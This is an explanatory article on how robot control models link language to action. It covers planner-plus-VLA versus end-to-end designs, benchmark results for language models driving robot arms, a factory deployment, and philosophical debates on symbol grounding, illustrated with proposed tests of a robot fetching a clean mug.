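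ARC separates reasoning from control at run time, since a separate VLM writes the traces while the policy moves the robot. But its training ties the two closely together. For π0.5, ARC jointly trains the backbone, the action expert and the part that reads the traces. It also trains on traces that contradict the demonstrated movement, which discourages the policy from ignoring them. Training the whole policy worked better than training only part of it. ARC is therefore evidence both for giving the policy a more detailed message and for teaching it to use that message.

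The traces can be out of date. In one example, the VLM wrote a new trace about once a second, and the policy executed each chunk of 15 actions, at 15 per second, before computing the next. The last action in a chunk could then depend on a trace about two seconds old. The VLM also works from camera views, so if a loose grip looked firm, its explanation would be confident and wrong.

### Program code

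Code can specify exact distances, conditions and loops. A policy with no memory fails when told to shake a bottle three times, but a program can count the shakes. A program can also check the gripper's sensors and try again if the gripper is empty. However, it reports only the errors that someone wrote a check for. If no function detects slipping, the program will continue as though the object were still in place.

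Results also depend on which functions the models can call. In CaP-X, a test reported by The Decoder, twelve language models wrote programs to control robots, and none matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt. Even the best models failed without human-designed functions, although letting them use more computation while solving the task closed much of the gap. A person who writes a function such as "grasp this object" has therefore already done part of the work of connecting words to movements.

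### General-purpose models as robot controllers

Since September 2026, much of the interest in separate systems has centered on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model. Williams reports that it can directly specify where a robot arm's gripper should go, instead of leaving this to a VLA. With a cheap arm and a reference picture, it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge on its fifth attempt. But it paused for seconds before each movement. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams, "Currently it's not very useful."

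Astra briefly had the highest average score on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks, ahead of π0.5. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* shows that Astra did very well on tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialized models had the opposite pattern, so a few more precision tasks in the benchmark could have changed the ranking. This is some of the clearest evidence that the two kinds of system fail at different kinds of tasks.

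Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, alongside other models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. The models controlled the robot by writing code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 trials, the most of any model, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

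The failures were mostly in handling objects. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none put any laundry in the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. In an extra test, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, but seven of the nine still didn't move gently enough and broke it at least once.

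Changing the control software can matter as much as changing the model. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With software that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes.

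*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test of putting a language model above a VLA. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude models and some competitors. When the models controlled a simulated arm directly, they completed at most 5.5% of LIBERO tasks. On a set of ten tasks, the success rate of the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, rose from 6% to 32% when it was given a cursor that it could move over the image to read the distance to an object. Much of its difficulty was evidently in locating things precisely.

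The researchers then let each language model accept, change or replace the actions proposed by MolmoAct, a VLA. On the standard tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode good actions too often. But on three new tasks in familiar scenes, where MolmoAct alone always failed, combinations with the strongest language models sometimes succeeded. This is consistent with a VLA's skill depending on familiar tasks, and with a language model sometimes being able to tell when the VLA's learned behavior no longer applies. Three tasks are too few to show how often that works.

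Berman and colleagues also replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. As models get better at reading images, a text-only interface becomes more of a handicap.

Longer jobs remain very hard. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes Robots' Last Exam, a set of 16 simulated workflows from places such as cafés and warehouses. With free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. When the models had to control a robot with a body and two jointed arms, none of the nine models completed any. Fable did complete 46 of 80 single tasks that began from a prepared state. At that rate, five independent steps would all succeed only 6% of the time, so failures on individual steps could explain much of the poor result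 on whole workflows. The workflows were the same for the grippers and the full robot, so the difference in results must come from control.

*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that general-purpose agents are enough for simulated tasks where the main difficulty is deliberate planning.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 in a car factory

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a system that, like earlier versions, separates a reasoning model from a vision-language-action model (VLA). In November 2026, the company announced that a humanoid robot using this system had succeeded 96% of the time on Mercedes-Benz production lines. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), the reasoning model followed the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands.

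The 96% comes from one job. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), the robot took metal brackets from bins and put them in trays in the order each car required. The models had a few weeks of additional training beforehand. The job was done in two factories, in Hungary and Germany, which makes it a harder test in some ways than a laboratory demonstration, but the task, the parts and the required result were all known in advance.

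The more than 200 laboratory tasks that DeepMind mentions were a separate evaluation. Scores for the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, varied widely between tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in and 32% for using a dustpan, all with the same type of hand. The 96% can't be fairly compared with Astra's 61%, which covers ten different tasks in changing rooms after only five practice runs each.

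The factory result shows that a planner and a VLA can work reliably together on a narrow job. It is only weak evidence that separating them made them reliable, because DeepMind hasn't reported how a VLA alone does on the same job. The extra training may have been enough to make the VLA reliable without a planner.

### The case for end-to-end training

End-to-end training adjusts the whole path from images and words to movements to improve the movements. Its main advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance what information the planner should pass to the controller. If a grasp fails because the vision system represents the rim of a bowl too coarsely, the error in the movement can change how the network represents rims. A separate planner that sends the instruction "pick up the bowl" receives no such correction. In VLM4VLA, performance fell when the vision encoder was frozen, which suggests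 that these corrections help.

A planner and a policy trained separately can also work poorly together, even if each is good on its own. If the planner's command is right 95% of the time and the policy carries out correct commands 90% of the time, the robot succeeds in about 86% of trials. Joint training could teach the policy to cope with the planner's typical mistakes. A poor match can also reduce performance, as Berman and colleagues found when adding a capable language model to a working VLA made it worse on familiar tasks.

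π0.5's results on LIBERO-Plus also favor the end-to-end approach. It averaged 84.6% across all the changes, compared with 69.7% for w²VLA, even though w²VLA had the simulator's outlines. The difference was largest when the camera moved, at 62 points. But π0.5 has 3.3 billion parameters and had already trained on a large collection of robot data, while w²VLA trained 56 million parameters from scratch on LIBERO. Tsagkas and colleagues suspect that π0.5 benefits from the variety of viewpoints and robots in that earlier data, and they propose training w²VLA's action network on similar data while keeping its language and vision parts frozen.

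The strongest argument against relying on end-to-end training alone is π0.5's behavior with the banana. Either more varied data or an interface that separates object from skill could break the link between them. Nobody has yet reported an experiment that shows which matters more. Researchers would need to train w²VLA's routing and an ordinary action expert on the same large robot dataset, with the same backbone and no help from the simulator, then test each with swapped skills and with a moved camera.

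## What would it take for a robot's words to be grounded?

w²VLA turns the word "banana" into a heatmap over the camera image, and a separate network uses the heatmap to move the arm. It's tempting to ask whether any part of that system knows what a banana is. The question is older than robot learning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called it the symbol grounding problem: how can the symbols inside a machine mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them?

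Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more characters. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) says the learner needs a way off this "merry-go-round", from the symbols to the things they refer to. Harnad thought the rule-based programs of his time lacked one too.

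He also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarizes. Two abilities come before language. Telling two inputs apart uses "iconic" representations, which preserve the form of what reaches the senses. Recognizing an input as a member of a category uses "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that mark the category. Together, these representations ground a basic set of words, and language can build the rest by combining those words. Someone who can recognize mugs and dirt can learn from words alone that a clean mug is a mug without dirt.

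A VLM has much of what Harnad asked for, since it connects words with features of images. But Coelho Mollo and Millière object that his solution only connects one internal representation with another, so it doesn't explain how the image features come to be about mugs. A robot also has a more practical problem, because finding the mug in the image isn't enough to pick it up.

### Four requirements

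Suppose there are two mugs in a kitchen, one of them with dried coffee inside, and someone says, "Bring me the clean mug." For these words to determine what the robot does in the right way, it needs four things:

- Reference: the words pick out the clean mug, wherever it stands.
- Affordance: the robot can tell what its own body can do with the mug.
- Consequence: the robot can tell what would count as having brought it.
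- Common ground: the robot and the speaker mean the same thing by the request.

Even identifying what a word refers to takes more than matching it to a shape, because the two mugs may look identical from the side. The robot may have to look inside them or remember which one somebody drank from.

Affordances depend on the body. A hand can hold a mug by its handle, but a wide two-finger gripper may have to hold it by the rim. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (Incao, Mazzola and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person with full hands who realizes that an elbow can push a door open.

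The rim grasp also shows why consequence is a separate requirement. If one greasy finger of the gripper goes inside the mug, the robot has found the right object and carried it successfully, but the speaker doesn't get a clean mug.

The idea of common ground comes from the study of conversation. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan wrote in 1991 that speakers and listeners try to establish that the listener has understood the speaker. One person may call a mug clean after rinsing it, and another only after it has been through the dishwasher. A robot that uses the first standard for a speaker who uses the second may bring a mug the speaker considers dirty, even if it perceives the mug correctly.

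Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that only one of them, reference, solves Harnad's symbol grounding problem. They may be right about the philosophical problem, but a robot needs more than reference to do what a speaker asks. When asked to bring a mug, it must both identify the right object and carry it without dropping it.

### Can a system learn meaning from text?

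Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that it can't. They define meaning as a relation between expressions $e$ and the intentions $i$ that speakers use them to convey:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

"Climbing towards NLU" defines understanding as recovering a speaker's communicative intent $i$ from an expression $e$. It argues that a model trained only on text has no way to learn the relation between the two, because it sees many examples of $e$ and none of $i$.

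In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. When Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

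The prediction that such a system would reveal its lack of understanding has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions of this sort. Another part of the argument has held up better. If someone put a coconut and a mango in front of the octopus, it wouldn't be able to say which was which, and a robot has to be able to do this with objects such as mugs.

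VLAs learn from images and movements as well as text, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. But their data still contain little information about intentions, because the sentence paired with a recording doesn't explain why anyone wanted the task done. If the clean mug was always the white one, there is no way to tell from the data whether the speaker cared about dirt or color.

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) explains that even a huge collection of text has systematic gaps, because people rarely write down what they assume everyone can see. The paper argues that meaning also requires perception, action and social use, and illustrates this with the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Text may reveal that oranges and baseballs both roll, and images add their shapes and surfaces. Only handling them shows how closely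 an orange resembles a baseball in the hand, and how much less force it can take.

The question is a weak test of a chatbot, because the answer may appear in its training text. It is a better guide to what a robot needs, since few written instructions for fetching a mug mention keeping your fingers out of it.

But a robot can have a body without learning through it. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, call current robot models only "weakly embodied" and compare their training to a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in an apparatus where one kitten walked around and its movements carried the other on a trolley. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that had walked later placed their paws correctly by sight and avoided a visual cliff. A robot that learns from remote-control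 recordings is in some ways like the kitten on the trolley.

But as Hoffmann and Patni acknowledge, the recordings contain the motor commands, which the carried kitten never received. VLAs do learn to grasp things from recordings alone, so passive learning evidently works better for them than it did for the kitten. The robots that practiced by trial and error and then adjusted better when an object moved are more relevant evidence that action helps. Neither the kitten experiment nor the robot experiment was about learning the meaning of words.

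### Reference without a body

By contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière think a system can achieve reference without a body or even a camera. In their view, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing through some chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it for carrying that information.

The second condition makes mistakes possible. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire, because it wasn't selected to signal it. Evolution selected certain neurons in the visual cortex to detect edges, so if they fire when there is no edge, their firing is an error.

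On this account, a chatbot can meet both conditions. People who see and handle mugs write about them, so text carries indirect information about mugs. When developers train the chatbot to be factually accurate, they favor internal states that carry correct information about the world.

Cojocariu (2026) replies in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that the model borrows its connection with the world from the human raters. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, whereas a chatbot only has to produce sentences that a rater approves of. This seems a fair description of the difference, but it isn't obvious that borrowing the connection rules out grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in a later post on their paper that most people's knowledge of quarks also comes from other people.

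They also argue in that post that a language model "bolted onto" a robot body does not become any more able to refer just because another part of the system moves. They are more positive about VLAs such as Gemini Robotics and the π models, in which training selects some internal states because they help the robot bring about particular results.

Imitation learning rewards a robot for matching the recorded commands, regardless of what its actions achieve. Suppose the clean mug stood on the drying rack in every demonstration. An internal state that tracks whatever is on the rack would reproduce the commands as well as one that tracks clean mugs. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, the robot's state for "the clean mug" might then successfully refer to whatever is on the rack, rather than to the clean mug. They allow for something like this when they suggest that a model's contents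 may be partly "alien".

So in some of the shortcuts described in earlier sections, the robot's internal states may refer to something other than what the speaker means. That would be a failure of common ground rather than a lack of reference. Training on success instead of imitation would help only if the robot also practiced in scenes where the clean mug isn't on the rack.

### Learning about the world before the words

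VLAs start from a model trained on language and images and add movement later. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that animals and children learn in the reverse order. They first build a world model by acting, and language then attaches to it. A world model in this sense has hidden states $z$, which the senses don't show directly, and a rule for how actions change them:

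$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

For the mug, $z$ could include its position when a box hides it and the amount of coffee left in it. The rule would predict that tilting a full mug spills the coffee. This state and rule are most relevant to affordance and consequence, which a link between a word and an image doesn't provide. Pezzulo and colleagues use a similar request, to pass a fragile cup carefully, and add that the listener needs to know what the speaker intends and what breaking the cup would mean to people.

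Their evidence comes mostly from animal brains. Rats, for example, have "grid cells" that track the animal's position, and some of this activity appears before the animal has any experience of navigation. Parts of the same system also respond when a rat has to find a particular pitch on a scale of sounds, as though the pitch were a place. This supports the idea that abilities evolved for movement can later serve more abstract thought.

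It doesn't show that robots have to learn in the same order. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, robot policies did much worse without a pretrained VLM, so starting from language and images helps current systems. World-action models such as ΔWAM partly test the alternative, but they still learn mainly from recordings. Nobody has tested the proposal at scale with a robot that gathers its own experience.

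### Should language shape the robot's categories?

The survey *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls Harnad's symbol grounding problem ill-posed because it starts from symbols that a designer has already chosen. The alternative is to let the robot form its own categories and attach words to them afterwards. *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models* (Fang, 2026) goes further and argues that training on language should never change the categories.

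In these experiments, a network had to sort images into 64 discrete symbols. Fang first compared four ways of processing the images, keeping the sorting step the same. The task was to identify which of 25 squares in a small grid world held an object. An encoder trained to predict video reached 28.1%, a small network trained in the grid world 26.1%, and CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, 23.1%. A network with random weights reached 12.5%.

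Fang concludes that physical interaction builds better symbols than language. But the video encoder was trained only on videos, without physical interaction, and captions rarely specify exact positions. The differences between encoders are also small, and each encoder had only three runs.

The second experiment let feedback from object names change the sorting. In the standard version, the network soon used only about two of its 64 symbols. Five modified versions kept more symbols in use but named the objects correctly at most 9.4% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing.

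Fang's remedy blocks the gradients from language and uses a table to count how often each name occurs with each symbol. If symbol 17 has appeared nine times with "mug" and once with "bowl", it maps to "mug". Another step splits a symbol when several objects share it. With 36 objects, the full method named 97.2% of them correctly, and 22.2% without the splitting.

Fang calls the failure of the other versions a structural limitation that tuning can't overcome. But Fang tested only six configurations of one sorting method, too few to establish that, and used a scripted teacher in place of the language model. VLAs mostly use continuous vectors, which aren't limited to a fixed list of symbols. When Fang applied language feedback to the continuous features before the sorting step, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points. The results are therefore a reason to keep language from rewriting a small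 set of discrete symbols, but a much weaker reason to keep it out of perception altogether.

This is consistent with knowledge insulation, which blocks gradients in the other direction, because either kind of training might damage what the system learned from the other. But Fang's method tests only whether the system can name an object, which is one part of reference, so a robot could pass by labeling every mug correctly even if it didn't know how to lift one.

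### Information that doesn't reach the arm

Researchers often look for grounding by training a probe on the network's internal state $h$. They may find, for example, that the probe can predict which mug the speaker asked for. This shows that $h$ contains the information, but not that the robot uses it.

Suppose $h$ contains two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is 1 if the requested mug is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The second, $h_2$, gives the side on which that mug stood in training. If the arm's sideways movement is

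$$a = 0 \cdot h_1 + 1 \cdot h_2$$

then a probe that reads $h_1$ will be right every time, and the arm will go to the old place every time. In a real network $h$ has thousands of numbers, and the action expert can ignore any direction in that space that didn't help it reproduce the demonstrations.

Information theory gives the same answer. Let $m$ be the mug that the speaker asked for. If the request can affect the movement only through $h$, then

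$$I(m; a) \le I(m; h)$$

The probe estimates the right-hand side, which is a ceiling. The left-hand side can be zero however high the ceiling is.

Jiang and colleagues' policies fit this description, since a probe could identify the requested object while the robot mostly went for another one. Coelho Mollo and Millière would not conclude from the probe alone that such a state refers to the object. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, they note that information counts as a representation only if the system exploits it, so the philosophical and engineering conditions largely agree here.

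To find out whether the robot uses a state, researchers have to change it. They could alter $h$ so that it encodes the other mug, keep the scene and everything else the same, and see where the arm goes. In the example, flipping $h_1$ would not affect the arm, while flipping $h_2$ would send it to the other side. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they replaced states, as did Zhang and colleagues when they blocked routes.

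Interventions may put the network in a state it would never enter by itself. They may also change more than the researcher intended, as when Chen and colleagues' replacement also contained a picture of another scene. Even if an intervention shows that words influence the arm, that isn't enough for grounding, because words also influence the arm through the instruction shortcut.

### Tests a robot could fail

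The four requirements are useful only if a robot can fail them visibly. The table gives seven tests with the two mugs.

| Test | Example | Requirement it bears on | How a robot could pass without meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a moved object | Swap the clean mug and the dirty one | Reference; affordance if the new place needs a new grasp | Always take the mug on one side |
| Change only the request | Ask for the dirty mug in the same scene | Reference | Look up where that mug stood in training |
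| Paraphrase the request | "Could I have the mug that's been washed?" | Reference and common ground | Ignore the words |
| Combine familiar parts in a new way | "Put the clean mug on the tray", after training on each part in other combinations | Reference, affordance and consequence | Have a close example in the training data |
| Make the request impossible | Remove the clean mug, or put it out of reach | Reference if it is absent; affordance if it is out of reach | Refuse everything |
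| Disturb the result | Take the mug out of the gripper on the way | Consequence | Repeat every task several times |
| Correct a misunderstanding | "No, I meant the one from the dishwasher" | Common ground | Always switch to the other mug |

The last column shows why the tests should be scored in matched groups. The first two tests together make four trials, with the mugs in either arrangement and a request for either mug. A robot succeeds in two of the four if it always takes the left mug, ignores the words and always brings the clean mug, or always goes to the named mug's old place. An average would give each of these robots 50%, the same score as a robot that is right half the time by luck.

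None of the three shortcuts gets all four trials right. If a group counts as passed only when every trial in it succeeds, each shortcut scores zero, and a robot that picks a mug at random passes one group in 16. The other tests need matched trials too, with a possible request for each impossible one and some corrections that confirm the robot's first choice.

Success rates alone don't show which requirement a robot failed, so a test should also record which mug the robot approached first and what it did afterwards. If the robot reaches for the clean mug but can't hold it, the problem is affordance or motor skill. If it grasps the mug but carries on with an empty gripper after someone takes the mug away, it isn't checking the consequences of its actions.

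Common ground is the hardest of the four to test because it depends on the particular speaker. The robot needs a rule for when to ask a question, but it must also act on the answer and remember next week what that person means by "clean".

### Passing the tests without understanding

The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing the language. To people outside, the person seems to understand Chinese. By the same reasoning, a robot could bring the right mug every time without understanding anything.

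Moving objects is a harder test than exchanging messages. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes a Turing test of words alone from one that also covers what a robot does in the world. The seven tests are a very small part of the second. One of Cojocariu's objections is that no test carried out in language can tell grounding from great skill with language, and it does not apply to these tests. But Cojocariu considers grounding an experience that organisms have, and so would still deny that the robot's words are grounded.

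Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, points out that the internal states of a simple feedback controller, like the one in a thermostat, also exist because they guide successful behavior. If that is enough for reference, thermostats refer. One can accept that they do in a thin sense, since a thermostat tracks only one quantity and would fail nearly everything in the table.

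Passing the tests wouldn't prove understanding or consciousness, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same of their account of reference. Alberts (2020), in *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, distinguishes a stronger reading of grounding from a weaker one and recommends the weaker for robots. That seems right for explaining brittleness, because whether the robot understands makes no difference to how often it brings the wrong mug.

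A more practical worry is that the robot could pass by memorizing cases. Two mugs on a counter with 100 possible places have $100 \times 99 = 9{,}900$ arrangements, and two possible requests make 19,800 cases. If a robot learned from a few hundred of these and then passed on cases drawn at random afterwards, it could not be recalling each one from memory. It might still be relying on something the cases share, such as the clean mug always being white, so the test should vary the color as well.

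### People also rely on habit and context

Someone who wants a clean mug at home opens the cupboard without checking the counter first. According to Incao and colleagues, human perception in general works this way: people interpret what they see and hear through past experience, and repeated experience forms customary contexts. Reaching for the usual shelf is not a good reason to think that a person doesn't know what "clean mug" means.

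Habit is often the best guess available. Suppose a person's clean mug is in the cupboard 95% of the time and on the drying rack otherwise, so the odds are 19 to 1 for the cupboard. The person then sees a wet mug on the rack, which is 100 times as likely if the clean mug is on the rack as if it is in the cupboard. The odds are now 100 to 19 for the rack, or about 84%, so the person should go to the rack. A robot that still reaches for the cupboard with the mug in plain view on the rack is behaving as if no image could change the odds.

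The tests should therefore allow habits and check whether present evidence can override them. Because people also slip, it is fairer to compare the robot with a person than to expect a score of 100%. The person should operate the same arm by remote control, with only the robot's camera images and the same sentence as guidance. If that person can't tell which mug is clean either, the camera images are inadequate, and the robot's wrong choice is weak evidence of how it interprets the word "clean".
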